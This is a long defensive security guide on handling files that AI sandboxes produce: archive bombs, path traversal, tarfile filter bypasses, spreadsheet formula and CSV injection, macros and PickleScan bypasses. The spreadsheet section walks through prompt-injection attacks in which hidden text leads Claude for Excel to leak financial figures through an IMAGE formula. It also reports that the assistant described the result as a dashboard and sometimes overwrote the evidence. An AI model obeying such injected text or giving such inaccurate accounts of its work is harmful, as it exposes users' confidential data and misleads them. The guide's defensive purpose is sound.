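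A document can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested Office files that looked normal on screen but gave a different impression in the text extracted for a model. In one example, a spreadsheet cell contains 1,000,000, but its number format makes Excel show $1,000. Each of the eight chat assistants and coding agents in the study was misled by at least one of five such attacks. The files were valid and contained no malicious code or commands, so a malware scanner or prompt injection detector had nothing to find. Li proposes working out from the file's formatting what a person would see and giving the model only that text. Without such a tool, users can compare any important figure in the model's answer with the document on their screen.

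## Limits on size and on unpacking archives

Code in a sandbox often packs several output files into one archive, such as a zip file, so the user has only one file to download. The host has to unpack the archive to check the files in it. The unpacked files may be far larger than the archive, or land outside the folder the host chose for them.

### How a zip bomb works

A zip bomb is a small archive that unpacks to a very large amount of data. *A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019) describes a 42 kB archive that unpacks to 5.5 GB. The expansion ratio (unpacked size divided by packed size) is about 129,000 to 1.

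Most zip archives use a compression method called DEFLATE. When a sequence of bytes repeats, DEFLATE replaces the repetition with a short instruction to copy the earlier bytes. One instruction can copy at most 258 bytes, or 2,064 bits, and takes at least two bits, so the compression ratio cannot exceed 1,032 to 1. A long file of zeros comes close to this limit, while ordinary text reaches about 3 or 4 to 1.

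Older zip bombs got past the compression limit of 1,032 to 1 by putting archives inside archives, since each layer can multiply the ratio by up to 1,032. The best-known one, 42.zip, is 42 kB. Its outermost layer unpacks to only 0.6 MB, but all six layers together unpack to 4.5 PB, or 4.5 million GB. Most unpackers stop after one layer, so 42.zip is dangerous only to programs that also open the inner archives, such as malware scanners.

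### Overlapping entries

Fifield's bomb needs only one round of unpacking. The table of contents at the end of a zip archive has an entry for each file, giving its name and the position of its packed data. Two entries can point to the same data. In one of Fifield's examples, a block of 1,000 bytes unpacks to 1 MB. The first file that uses the block takes up 1,078 bytes of the archive, including its headers, but each further file adds only a 47-byte entry. With enough entries, the ratio of unpacked to packed size approaches 21,277 to 1.

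Some unpackers reject this simple version because each file's name also appears in a header just before its data, and a shared header can match only one name. Fifield gave each file its own header and made the headers of later files part of the contents of earlier ones. DEFLATE allows this because its data can include uncompressed stretches. All the names then match, and every file still ends with the same shared block.

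The output is largest when the shared block takes up about half the archive and the headers take up the other half. With sizes in bytes, it is then roughly:

unpacked size = 1,032 × (packed size)² ÷ 324

The 324 in the formula is four times the 81 bytes of headers that each file needs. For the 42 kB archive, the formula gives 5.7 GB, slightly more than the real figure because it ignores the space file names take up. Because the formula squares the archive's size, an archive twice as large unpacks to four times as much. Fifield's 10 MB bomb unpacks to 281 TB, close to the most an ordinary zip archive can hold. With an extension for larger archives, a 46 MB bomb unpacks to 4.5 PB.

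### How unpackers responded

Six of the seven zip parsers that Fifield tested in 2019 unpacked his two smaller zip bombs. The seventh reads an archive from start to finish without first reading the table of contents, so it cannot process overlapping entries.

The web version of Fifield's *A better zip bomb* describes how developers responded. Mark Adler wrote a patch that makes UnZip, the standard Unix program for zip files, reject overlapping entries. The Linux distribution Debian adopted the patch, then found that it caused problems with some Java archives and with a file that Firefox uses. SUSE, another distributor, decided to do nothing. A user in the Hacker News thread *A better zip bomb (2019)* reports that Debian's UnZip now stops with an error, but only after unpacking the first file, which is 21 MB. Python's zipfile module has rejected overlapping entries since 2024.

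Böck (2019) reported in *clamav* that Fifield's files kept the open-source malware scanner ClamAV busy for an extremely long time, and that interrupting the scan did not stop the background service. The first fix compared only neighbouring entries and missed other overlaps, so a later one added a time limit. On iPhones running iOS 12 and 13, just previewing a bomb could use up the cache storage.

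Fifield disputes that UnZip had a bug, because it followed the zip specification. He argues that developers should limit the time, memory and disk space that the unpacker can use, rather than try to recognise every kind of bomb. The early detectors support his argument, since ClamAV's first detector missed some bombs and Debian's detector rejected good files. Checking for overlaps is still worthwhile as a quick first test, as Fifield accepts, but the unpacker also needs these limits.

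### Counting bytes during unpacking

Each entry in a zip archive records the file's unpacked size. A host could add up these sizes and refuse the archive if the total is too high, but whoever creates the archive can understate them. In Fifield's tests, UnZip accepted files that were larger than their recorded size.

Inspecting the archive with a separate program can also fail because the zip format has no single agreed method for finding the table of contents. The inspecting program and the unpacker may find different tables and therefore different files.

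The unpacker has to count the bytes as it unpacks them. It can unpack 64 kB at a time, add each block to a running total, and compare the total with the limit before writing the block to disk. If the total exceeds the limit, it stops and deletes what it has written. The Python library safetar enforces its size limits on tar archives this way, without relying on the sizes in the headers. A program that unpacks a whole file into memory before measuring it may run out of memory before it can check the size.

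Declared sizes can still save time. If they add up to more than the limit, the host can refuse the archive without unpacking anything.

### What each limit prevents

A single limit on size is not enough, because archives can exhaust different resources:

| Limit | Failure it prevents | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each file | One huge file crashes the program that opens it | Many medium-sized files |
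| Total size | The disk fills up and other users' work stops | Millions of empty files |
| Number of files | The file system runs out of entries, or later checks take hours | A few very large files |
| Expansion ratio | A tiny archive causes a lot of work | A large archive with a modest ratio |
| Nesting depth | The host keeps unpacking archives inside archives | Overlapping entries in a single layer |
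| Time | A parser gets stuck | Data that a fast disk can write before the time runs out |
| Memory | An unpacker or image decoder takes all the machine's memory | Data written straight to disk |

Fifield's 42 kB bomb contains 250 files of about 22 MB each. It would pass limits of 100 MB per file and 1,000 files, but would exceed a total limit of 500 MB. The depth limit matters for archives that contain a copy of themselves, because a program that opens every inner archive would never finish. The smallest one Fifield lists is 440 bytes.

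A time limit also catches failures that produce no output. In June 2026, Python's *Security-announce* mailing list (2026) reported a flaw that could make the tarfile module loop forever when it read an archive as a stream (CVE-2026-11972). A parser stuck in such a loop may not check a clock, so the operating system should enforce the time limit from outside. It should also enforce the limits on memory and disk space.

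A time limit doesn't protect the disk. Fifield tried his zip bombs on the software behind Mozilla's site for browser add-ons. The software stopped unpacking after a set time and later cleaned up, but until it stopped, the files grew as fast as the disk could write. A disk that writes 1 GB per second can fill up with 60 GB in a minute.

### Combining a total cap with a ratio cap

If a host caps the total unpacked size at 500 MB and the expansion ratio at 100 to 1, it stops unpacking at 500 MB or at 100 times the packed size, whichever is smaller. The ratio cap therefore sets the limit for archives under 5 MB, and the total cap sets it for larger ones.

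| Packed size | 100 times the packed size | Unpacking stops at |
|---|---|---|
| 42 kB | 4.2 MB | 4.2 MB |
| 1 MB | 100 MB | 100 MB |
| 5 MB | 500 MB | 500 MB |
| 10 MB | 1 GB | 500 MB |

The total cap alone would protect the disk from any one archive. The ratio cap mainly saves the host work when someone sends many small archives. A thousand copies of Fifield's 42 kB bomb would make the host write 500 GB with only the total cap, but 4.2 GB with both caps.

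Compression ratios multiply in nested archives. Two layers of 1,000 to 1 give 1,000,000 to 1, so a 1 kB archive can contain a 1 MB archive that unpacks to 1 GB. If the host applied the 100 to 1 cap to each layer separately, two layers could still reach 10,000 to 1. The host should keep one running total of unpacked bytes for all layers and compare it with the size of the outermost archive. A Word or Excel file is itself a zip archive, so it adds another layer if the host opens it.

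Nesting can also occur inside a single file. Fifield mentions a 2.6 kB PDF by Didier Stevens that uses repeated compression to hold 1 GB of data. A PDF parser therefore needs its own limit on how many times it will decompress the same data.

### Images that need gigabytes of memory

To display or re-encode an image, a decoder turns the file into pixels, often at 4 bytes each. At that rate, an image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels needs 10 GB of memory. PNG also uses DEFLATE and can store a two-colour picture with one bit per pixel, so a PNG with these dimensions takes up only about 300 kB if the whole picture is one colour. A limit on file size would not catch it.

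An image decoder reserves memory according to the width and height declared at the start of the file, so the host can read those two numbers first and refuse the image if their product is too high. An attacker can't evade this check by declaring a smaller size, because the decoder will then produce a smaller image or return an error. By default, Pillow warns about images above roughly 89 million pixels and refuses those above twice that number.

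A 4,000 by 3,000 chart has 12 million pixels, so charts hardly ever exceed Pillow's limit. Some satellite images and microscope scans do, and a host that expects these can set a higher limit for them. For animations, the limit should cover all the frames the decoder keeps in memory at once. The worker that decodes images still needs a memory limit, because a bug can make the decoder use far more memory than the image requires.

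### Copying files out of a container

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers, and the command kubectl cp in its command-line tool, kubectl, copies files out of a container. According to Alibaba Cloud, Kubernetes runs the tar program inside the container to pack the file into an archive, sends the archive to the user's machine and unpacks it there. An attacker who controls the container can replace the tar program and send back any archive they like.

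An archive stores a path for each file, and in a path two dots mean the parent folder. If an unpacker adds the path ../../startup to its destination folder without checking it, it writes the file two folders above the destination. This is called path traversal, and kubectl cp was vulnerable to it in 2018 (CVE-2018-1002100). According to Cisco, the fix removed the two-dot steps from the paths.

The 2018 fix left symbolic links unsafe. NVD's *CVE-2019-1002101* (2019) explains that kubectl's unpacking function could both create and follow them. As in the Claude Code flaw, an archive could supply a link to the user's home folder and then a file whose path went through that link. Neither path would contain two dots, so the fix had no effect on them.

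Kubernetes fixed this flaw in version 1.14.0 and in updates to three older versions, but more flaws followed that year, including another path traversal, CVE-2019-11249. Launchpad's *CVE 2019-11251* describes an attack that combined two symbolic links to place a file outside the destination. Current versions of kubectl skip symbolic links and print a warning.

The researcher who wrote about the first 2019 flaw for Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, was surprised that Kubernetes still used the same design after the 2018 flaw. The design is convenient because nearly every container already has a tar program. But the host has no reason to trust that program, so safety depends on how carefully the host unpacks the archive.

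AI sandboxes can have the same dependence. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, needs a tar program in the container to read files from a Docker sandbox, according to the institute's documentation, *Sandboxing*. *Sandboxing* also warns that a capable model may gain administrator rights in its container, which would let it replace the tar program.

### Python's tarfile filters

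Many hosts unpack tar archives with Python's tarfile module. The tar format can store almost anything in a Unix file system, including links, file permissions and device files, which give access to hardware. Python's documentation describes three filters that limit what an archive can do:

- The fully_trusted filter changes nothing.
- The tar filter removes leading slashes from file names, refuses files that would end up outside the destination and clears some risky permissions.
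- The data filter also refuses device files and any link that leads outside the destination, and it ignores the file owners recorded in the archive.

Python introduced the filters in version 3.12 and later added them to some older versions. It has used the data filter by default since version 3.14. The documentation still warns against unpacking untrusted archives without inspecting them first. All three filters let a tar bomb through, and the documentation says that they do not prevent denial of service.

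In June 2025, Python's *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module* announced four ways around the filters. The worst, CVE-2025-4517, let an archive write files anywhere outside the destination, even with the data filter on. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (2025) lists its severity as 9.4 out of 10. A fifth flaw caused refused files to be extracted anyway in programs that had set Python to skip them and continue.

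The announcement included a few lines of code for people who could not update immediately. The code was meant to reject archives with suspicious links, but it checked only hard links (additional names for an existing file), not symbolic links. Seth Larson, who had sent the announcement, posted a replacement 25 minutes later.

More flaws followed in 2026. In one (CVE-2026-7774), link entries with empty or folder-like names redirected later files outside the destination. Another (CVE-2026-11940) bypassed the fix for one of the 2025 flaws. Python checked a symbolic link at the location given in the archive but could then create it in a higher folder. A relative link starts from the folder it is in, so a link to ../data stays inside the destination from a subfolder but leads outside it from the top level.

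Ulbrych (2026), in *[CVE-2026-19672] tarfile extraction filter bypass allows creation of directories outside the destination*, announced a milder flaw in August. Python checked where a file would end up, but created the folders along the way from the path as written. An archive could therefore create empty folders outside the destination, but not files.

In the last two cases, Python checked one path and used another. More fixes to the filters will help, but a host can avoid most of these problems by accepting only ordinary files and folders and refusing every link. This doesn't affect users who want charts and reports. If a software project depends on links, the host can allow them but unpack the archive in an isolated worker that can write only to the destination folder.

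### Unpacking into a new folder

Python's documentation recommends unpacking into a new temporary folder. An empty folder contains no links from earlier runs, and the host can delete the whole folder if something goes wrong, which matters because Python does not clean up after an extraction that fails halfway. A random folder name also defeats the August flaw, because exploiting it requires the archive to contain the destination's name.

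The host should check the files only after unpacking has finished. A tar archive may contain two files with the same path, and the second normally overwrites the first. A host that approved each file as it arrived could therefore approve a harmless version and deliver a harmful one. On Windows and most Macs, the same can happen with Report.txt and report.txt, because their file systems treat the two names as one.

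If nobody needs the original folder structure, the host can avoid path traversal more simply by storing each file under a name it chooses, such as a number. It can keep the original names in a list and show them to the user as text.

### Limits in real systems

Alibaba Cloud's *Untrusted code* advises customers who run AI-generated code to limit an archive's format, size, nesting depth and total unpacked size before extracting it. It also advises them to limit the number of output files and the amount of data they download from the sandbox. The page recommends no particular sizes, which is reasonable because a video service and a chart generator need very different ones. Its example code does set time limits of five minutes for the sandbox and one minute for a command.

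Other systems have published fixed limits. Tailscale's *Sandbox reference* lists them for an AI assistant's sandbox. Gumloop's *Why Did My Sandbox Output Get Truncated?* (2026) explains how the company's agents handle long results.

| System | What it limits | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | File reads | 100 MB | The read fails with an error |
| Inspect | Output of a command | 10 MB | Inspect drops the beginning and reports success |
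| Tailscale | File reads | 16,000 bytes | The tool cuts the text, and the model can ask for other lines |
| Tailscale | Output of a command | 1 MiB | The tool cuts the output |
| Gumloop | Results of a tool | A number of characters | The agent saves the full result to a file and shows a preview |

Most of these limits protect the program that runs the model or keep text within the amount the model can take in. They do little against archive bombs. A 42 kB bomb is far below Inspect's limit for file reads, so a host that unpacks the files it reads also needs the limits on unpacking.

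### Large files that users asked for

Any cap will reject some legitimate files. A user may want a two-hour video or a copy of a large database. A harmless log that repeats the same line thousands of times, or a table of mostly zeros, can have an expansion ratio well above 100 to 1.

The host can allow a fixed amount of unpacked data, say 50 MB, before the ratio cap applies. A 200 kB archive of logs that unpacks to 40 MB would then pass, despite its ratio of 200 to 1. Unpacking Fifield's small bomb would stop at 50 MB instead of 4.2 MB, which is still harmless on most machines unless someone sends thousands of them.

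The user or operator can set a higher total cap before the code runs. The model should not be able to raise the cap itself, because an injected prompt could make it do so. The code can also split a large result into several files, or leave out intermediate data that the user didn't ask for.

### Refusing a file or cutting it short

When output exceeds a limit, the host can refuse it or deliver only part of it. Inspect does both, as the table shows. Its limits are meant to stop runaway output from exhausting memory or hanging a test, and UK AISI says such output usually indicates an error by the model. Keeping the end of a command's output can help a model find error messages, which usually appear there.

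Truncating output works badly when another program uses the output as data. Suppose a script prints a year of sales as 12 MB of comma-separated lines, about 1 MB for each month, and another program adds them up. Inspect drops the first 2 MB, so January and February are missing. The total is too low but looks plausible, and because Inspect reported success, nobody has a reason to check it. If Inspect had refused the output, there would be no total, but the user would know something had gone wrong.

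JSON, a common format for structured data, usually fails to parse if the beginning is missing, which makes the loss easy to notice, but logs and comma-separated tables often remain readable with thousands of lines gone. UK AISI warns that command output may be incomplete without any error. It advises developers to write large results to a file and read that instead, because reading a file above the limit always produces an error.

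Cutting output short is acceptable if the reader can see that it happened and can get the rest, as with Gumloop's previews. Refusal is safer for a file the user will download, because a truncated workbook may not open, while a truncated table may open without any warning that data is missing. The refusal should include the limit and the size the output reached, so the model can try again with a smaller file or the user can ask for a higher limit.

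## Formulas and macros in generated office documents

In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor tricked Claude for Excel, Anthropic's spreadsheet assistant, into sending figures from a confidential financial model to an outside server. The workbook contained no macros. The assistant wrote one formula, and Excel sent the figures when it calculated that formula.

### How a formula sent out a company's figures

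In the attack described in PromptArmor's *CellShock*, a user has a workbook with a company's revenue, costs and projections. To compare the company with its industry, the user copies in growth statistics from an outside source. The statistics include a prompt injection in blue text on a blue background. It tells Claude that a private tool can draw pictures of spreadsheet data, and that Claude can reach the tool through Excel's IMAGE function. The attack then runs as follows:

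1. The user asks Claude to summarise the model and generate a visualisation.
2. Claude asks for permission to set a range of cells, under the heading "Add visualization". The request does not show the formula.
3. The user agrees, and Claude writes an IMAGE formula into an empty cell. The address in the formula belongs to the attacker's server and ends with a summary of the company's finances.
4. Excel requests the picture from that address. The server receives the whole address, including the summary, and records it.
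5. The server returns a white picture one pixel in size, so the cell looks empty.

Claude told the user it had inserted a professional financial dashboard. In some tests, it looked at the cell before the picture had loaded, assumed there was an error and replaced the formula with an ordinary chart, which removed the evidence.

Excel can warn users before a workbook connects to the internet, but it gave no warning here because the user had created the workbook on their own computer. PromptArmor lists four other situations in which Excel doesn't warn users, such as when the user has marked the file or its folder as trusted.

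Microsoft's *IMAGE function* gives a limit of 255 characters for the address, but explains that a formula can avoid the limit by taking the address from another cell. Excel also blocks addresses that redirect. PromptArmor suggests that an attacker could use a redirect on a reputable site to make the formula look trustworthy, but this would not work with IMAGE if Microsoft's description is right.

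### What the vendors changed

Before PromptArmor's report, Anthropic's *Claude for Excel*, a help page from the beta, had warned that an injected prompt could leak data through formulas, and it named IMAGE among the functions that users could approve or refuse. But users could not see the formula, so they could not make a sensible decision about it. Anthropic then added a red warning that shows the full formula. PromptArmor found that the warning did not always appear and that invisible characters in the address could still hide data. The new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, resisted the injection much better, but the attack still worked with Sonnet 4.5, which remained available to users.

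Ramp, a finance software company, had the same problem in its spreadsheet tool, which inserted formulas without asking. According to PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, Ramp received a report of the problem on 19 February 2026 and said on 16 March that it had fixed it.

PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes a more damaging attack, in which an injected prompt made ChatGPT run an attacker's script. The script followed links between workbooks and copied 12 of them, although the user had turned off automatic edits. PromptArmor says OpenAI sent only an automated reply before the report came out on 27 May. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors, so it benefits from alarming findings. The changes at Anthropic and Ramp support its first two reports, but only PromptArmor's own account supports this one.

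Anthropic now tells customers to use Claude for Excel only with trusted spreadsheets and to review each confirmation carefully. This advice is hard to follow because people often use such assistants on other people's data. The example requests in Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* include copying line items from an invoice and fitting imported CSV data to the user's own format.

The same IMAGE formula works even if a model writes it in a sandbox with no network connection, because Excel makes the request later, on the user's computer. The formula can build the address from cells that are still empty when the host checks the workbook. Once the user enters figures in those cells, Excel recalculates the formula and sends the figures as part of the address. A scan for confidential data would find nothing, so the host has to check which functions the workbook uses.

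### What an office file contains

Modern Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are zip archives of files called parts, most of them in XML. The Library of Congress' *XLSX Transitional (Office Open XML), ISO 29500:2008-2016, ECMA-376, Editions 1-5* describes the layout of an Excel workbook. One folder holds a file for each worksheet, a separate file lists the type of every part, and relationship files record how the parts are connected.

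In a worksheet's XML, a cell with a formula has one element for the formula and usually another for its last result. A preview program can display the saved result without calculating anything. If the saved result is 120, the preview may show 120 even if the formula would give a different number, so viewing a preview does not check the formulas.

Macros are small programs, usually written in Microsoft's VBA language. Excel stores them in a separate part of the file, which ICAEW's *Excel Tip of the Week 441* identifies as vbaProject.bin. But Rice (2006) explains in *Introducing the Office (2007) Open XML File Formats* that anyone can rename the parts as long as they update the relationships. A checker should therefore look for the type and relationship that Microsoft's *2.1.7.56 VBA Project* specifies for macros, rather than the part's name.

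Office documents can contain four main kinds of active content:

| Kind | What it can do | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | Run commands with the user's permissions | When the document opens or the user clicks something, if Office allows macros |
| Formula | Calculate a value, and with some functions contact a server or another program | When Excel calculates the cell |
| External link | Fetch a picture, template or another workbook's data, or query a database | When the document opens or updates its data |
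| Embedded object | Open a file stored inside the document, possibly in another program | Usually when the user double-clicks it |

A document's author can use external links to misuse the user's access to other systems. Microsoft's *Block or unblock external content in Office documents* describes a workbook that queries a database its author cannot reach. When a colleague with access opens the workbook, Excel can run the query with the colleague's credentials, making Excel another confused deputy, like the worker at Hugging Face.

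By default, Excel prompts the user before it opens a data connection or updates links to other workbooks. It also blocks Dynamic Data Exchange (DDE), an old way of passing data between applications, from starting other programs. A newer default disables links to file types that an organisation has blocked. Winaero's *Microsoft to Block External Links to Certain Files in Excel* gives October 2025 to July 2026 as the planned rollout. Microsoft's *External workbook links to blocked file types will be disabled by default* says existing links keep the last value they loaded but no longer update. This is safer, but someone who doesn't notice may base a decision on an old figure.

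These defaults also depend on Excel working correctly. In March 2026 Microsoft fixed an Excel flaw rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity (CVE-2026-26144). TechRadar's *This 'fascinating' Microsoft Excel security flaw teams up spreadsheets and Copilot Agent* (2026) reports that a malicious workbook could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out data when the user only viewed the file in the preview pane.

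### When text in a CSV file becomes a formula

A CSV file is plain text in which each line is a row and commas separate the cells. It cannot contain macros, but it also has no way to mark a cell as text, so the program that opens it has to guess. Suppose a model exports these customer comments:

```
Customer,Comment
Ana,Delivered on time
Ben,=2+3
```

A text editor shows Ben's comment as he typed it, but Excel treats it as a formula and displays 5. This formula is harmless, but Ben could have typed one that contacts a server. This weakness is known as CSV injection. The model made no obvious mistake, since it copied the comments accurately.

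Excel may also treat a cell as a formula if it starts with a plus sign, a minus sign or an at sign. Enclosing the cell in quotation marks doesn't help, because Excel removes them before it interprets the contents. A common remedy is to put an apostrophe before the first character of any such cell, but this changes the data. Another program will read the apostrophe as part of the cell's contents, and a negative number may turn into text. The exporting code can avoid some of this damage by leaving cells alone if they contain only a valid number.

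If people will read the table in Excel, an XLSX workbook is a better choice than a CSV file because it records whether each cell contains text or a formula. The code still has to set this correctly. For example, the Python library openpyxl turns text that starts with an equals sign into a formula unless the code says otherwise. The code should also give these cells Excel's text format, or the text may become a formula when someone edits the cell and presses Enter. Programs that need the original data can use an unchanged CSV file, with a warning not to open it in a spreadsheet program.

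### The internet mark that blocks macros

Users who opened a downloaded document with macros used to see a warning bar and could run the macros with one click. In April 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet in Office on Windows, and the new warning has no button to enable them. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that the change does not apply to Office on Macs, phones or the web.

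Office recognises these files by the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to files from untrusted places. The label contains a zone number. By default, Office blocks macros in files from zone 3, the internet, but not in files from zone 2, the user's trusted sites. It first checks for exceptions, such as a folder the user has marked as trusted or a signature from a trusted publisher. Users can also remove the mark by ticking a box in the file's properties.

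VMRay's *What has Microsoft changed about Office macros?* explains that Windows stores the mark in a separate data stream attached to the file. It is not part of the workbook's own contents, so a program that copies only those contents loses it. A generated workbook has no mark while it is on the operator's server. The user's browser normally adds one during the download, but the workbook can also reach the user without it:

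- The service saves the workbook to OneDrive, and Microsoft's sync program copies it to the user's computer. Microsoft confirms that such files have no mark.
- The user opens the workbook from the OneDrive website with the "Open in Desktop App" option.
- The user downloads a zip archive. The browser marks the archive, but some unpackers do not pass the mark on to the files inside, a gap that rfc1918's *Mark of the Web* describes from an attacker's point of view.
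- The user copies the workbook to a USB stick with the FAT32 file system, which cannot store the mark.
- A coding agent on the user's computer creates the workbook there, so no download takes place.

Without the Mark of the Web, Office applies its ordinary macro settings, which by default disable macros but let the user enable them with one click. A user who has just asked for the workbook has little reason not to click. The operator usually cannot control how the file reaches the user, so the host should deal with macros before delivery.

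### Refusing, rebuilding or converting

A host can choose between four controls, or combine them:

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse files with macros | Macros | Formulas, links and embedded objects | Automation that depends on macros |
| Write outside data as text | Formulas hidden in that data | Formulas the model writes on purpose | Almost nothing |
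| Rebuild the file from permitted parts | Macros, links, objects and functions not on the list | Misleading text and numbers | Features the rebuilding tool cannot copy |
| Convert the pages to images | All active content | Misleading text and numbers that are visible | Formulas, sorting and editing |

Refusing macros causes the least disruption. The usual Python libraries can copy macros from an existing workbook but not create them, so macros in a generated workbook probably came from a file the user uploaded. Refusing only .xlsm files isn't enough, because XLSB workbooks and old XLS files can also contain macros, as SheetJS's *VBA and Macros* shows. If a user asks for a macro, the model can supply the code as text for the user to read and paste into Excel.

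The host can remove active content by deleting unwanted parts from the original file or by building a new file. Deletion keeps more of the document, but any part the tool doesn't recognise stays in. A rebuilding tool copies only permitted values, formulas and formatting into a new workbook, so unfamiliar features disappear. Security companies sell such tools under the name content disarm and reconstruction. Operators should test a tool on their own workbooks and compare the calculated results before and after, because even a tool that returned blank workbooks would have a high removal rate.

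Some tools replace each formula with its saved result. This can leave blank cells in a generated workbook, because libraries such as openpyxl write formulas without calculating them. Before running such a tool, the host has to recalculate the workbook in a spreadsheet program, in an isolated worker without network access.

Dangerzone, an open-source program made for journalists who receive documents from strangers, uses the most drastic method. It opens a document in an isolated container without network access and turns each page into pixels. It then builds a new PDF from the pixels and can run text recognition to make it searchable. Macros, links and formulas are lost because only pixel colours leave the container. The blue-on-blue instruction in PromptArmor's attack would also disappear, provided the text and background were exactly the same colour. But the method suits letters and reports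 much better than spreadsheets. A wide table may spread over several pages, and the reader can no longer sort it or see how a total was calculated.

As with plain text files, removing active content does not remove instructions aimed at a model. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*, reports that hidden text in a Word file made Copilot alter a report and copy the same text into the finished document, which could then affect the next one. Two Microsoft fixes did not close the underlying flaw. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* points out that the internet mark and rules on signed macros don't help either, because they were designed to stop code.

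### Keeping a financial model usable

A user who asks for a financial model wants to change the discount rate and see the new valuation. If the host converts the model to images or replaces its formulas with numbers, the user will have to ask for another version or rebuild it by hand, so neither control makes sense as a default for this kind of file.

The host can instead keep formulas that use only permitted functions. A typical spreadsheet model needs arithmetic, sums, conditions, lookups and a few financial functions, none of which has to contact a server. A list of forbidden functions could be incomplete, as Anthropic's list of functions that require confirmation has been. During the beta, that list had only WEBSERVICE under external data fetching. Anthropic later added several more, including STOCKHISTORY and TRANSLATE. The longer list still omits HYPERLINK, which PromptArmor includes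 among the functions that can leak data, although the user has to click the link first.

The checker has to read formulas the way Excel does. Searching for the word IMAGE would flag a harmless product description and miss functions that nobody thought to search for. The checker also has to look outside the cells, because a workbook can name a formula in one part and use that name in another. INDIRECT is difficult to check because it builds a cell reference from text while Excel is calculating, so the checker may not be able to tell which cells it will read. Some legitimate spreadsheets use INDIRECT, but the host can ask the AI model to write an ordinary reference instead.

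If a workbook needs share prices or exchange rates, the host can fetch them from an approved source before the code runs and have the code write them as plain numbers with a date. The user then has to request an update when prices change. Someone who needs live prices can accept a connection to a named data provider, but before delivering the workbook, the host should show the full address and the cells whose contents go into it. The user's organisation can also restrict Excel's outside connections for all staff, as PromptArmor recommends. This restriction also covers workbooks the host never checked.

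## Malware scanning and the bypasses of PickleScan

Python programs often save trained machine learning models as pickle files, and loading a pickle file runs the instructions in it. PickleScan is an open-source scanner that searches these files for dangerous instructions, and Hugging Face runs it on the models people upload. In 2025 the security company JFrog found three ways to get a harmful file past it.

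### A file format that is also a program

Suppose a user asks an agent to train a model that predicts which customers will cancel their subscriptions. The agent's code trains the model in the sandbox and saves it as model.pt. The user then loads the file on a company server, where the sandbox's limits do not apply.

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe a pickle file as a sequence of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. When a program saves an object, Python writes the instructions that will rebuild it. Loading the file carries them out:

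1. An instruction imports a function by its name.
2. Other instructions supply values, such as numbers or text.
3. A further instruction calls the function with those values and keeps the result.
4. When the instructions end, Python hands the finished object to the program.

An ordinary pickle model file imports and calls functions to rebuild arrays of numbers. A harmful one can import a function that runs operating system commands and pass it a command. The command runs before the program receives the object, so inspecting the object afterwards is too late.

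PyTorch, a popular library for training models, uses pickle by default, so an agent that follows common practice is likely to leave a pickle file. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Researchers have also found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

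### The three flaws JFrog reported

PickleScan reads a pickle file's instructions without running them. It lists the functions the file would import and compares them with a blocklist. It cannot reject every import, because harmless models need some.

JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes the three flaws, each of which JFrog rates 9.3 out of 10 for severity:

- **A misleading extension (CVE-2025-10155).** An attacker gave an ordinary pickle file an extension that PyTorch uses, such as .bin. PickleScan chose its PyTorch parser because of the extension, and the parser failed with an error. PyTorch looks at the contents instead, so it loaded the file and ran the harmful instructions.
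- **A damaged checksum (CVE-2025-10156).** PyTorch usually packs a model into a zip archive, which stores a checksum for each file inside. If a checksum was wrong, the Python module that PickleScan used to open the archive raised an error and the scan stopped. PyTorch's standard build skips this check and loads the model anyway.
- **An incomplete blocklist (CVE-2025-10157).** PickleScan blocked asyncio, a Python module that can start other programs, but compared only exact names. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-10157*, an attacker could import the same abilities from a part of the module called asyncio.unix_events.

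JFrog reported the flaws on 29 June 2025, and PickleScan's developers fixed all three in version 0.0.31 on 2 September. MITRE's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025) confirms that versions up to 0.0.30 had the extension flaw. JFrog's article calls the flaws zero-days, but it came out in December, three months after the fix.

### Two programs reading the same bytes

JFrog points out that PickleScan works only if it interprets a file exactly as PyTorch does. In both the extension and checksum flaws, the two interpreted files differently. The blocklist flaw fits this explanation less well, because PickleScan read the name correctly but, unlike Python, did not treat a submodule as part of its parent module.

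The same kind of mismatch caused an earlier bypass. OSV's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) describes a counting error that made PickleScan stop just short of the first instruction when searching backward through a file. The error also affected the model scanner ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanner. PickleScan 0.0.27 fixed it.

A scanner would have difficulty copying PyTorch's behaviour exactly, because PyTorch keeps changing and accepts some damaged files. A host that checks output files can refuse irregular models, as it would a mislabelled chart. Hugging Face has less freedom to refuse them because it hosts older models that people still use.

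### Bypasses after the fix

Researchers kept finding ways around the blocklist. OSV's *GHSA-3329-ghmp-jmv5* (2025) records one that version 0.0.33 fixed. OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* (2026) describes a way to hide a call to eval, a function that runs text as Python code. Version 1.0.1 fixed this. According to GitLab, version 1.0.3 corrected how PickleScan checks a number that identifies PyTorch files. AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* reports another blocklist bypass, fixed in version 1.0.4.

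JFrog defends blocklists, arguing that a strict allowlist slows developers down and that they may turn it off as a result. It also sells a scanner and the research that keeps its blocklist up to date. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456*, an advisory on another flaw fixed in 1.0.4, suggests treating unknown functions as dangerous or switching to an allowlist. The repeated bypasses support this advice, and the Keras flaw supports it for HDF5 files.

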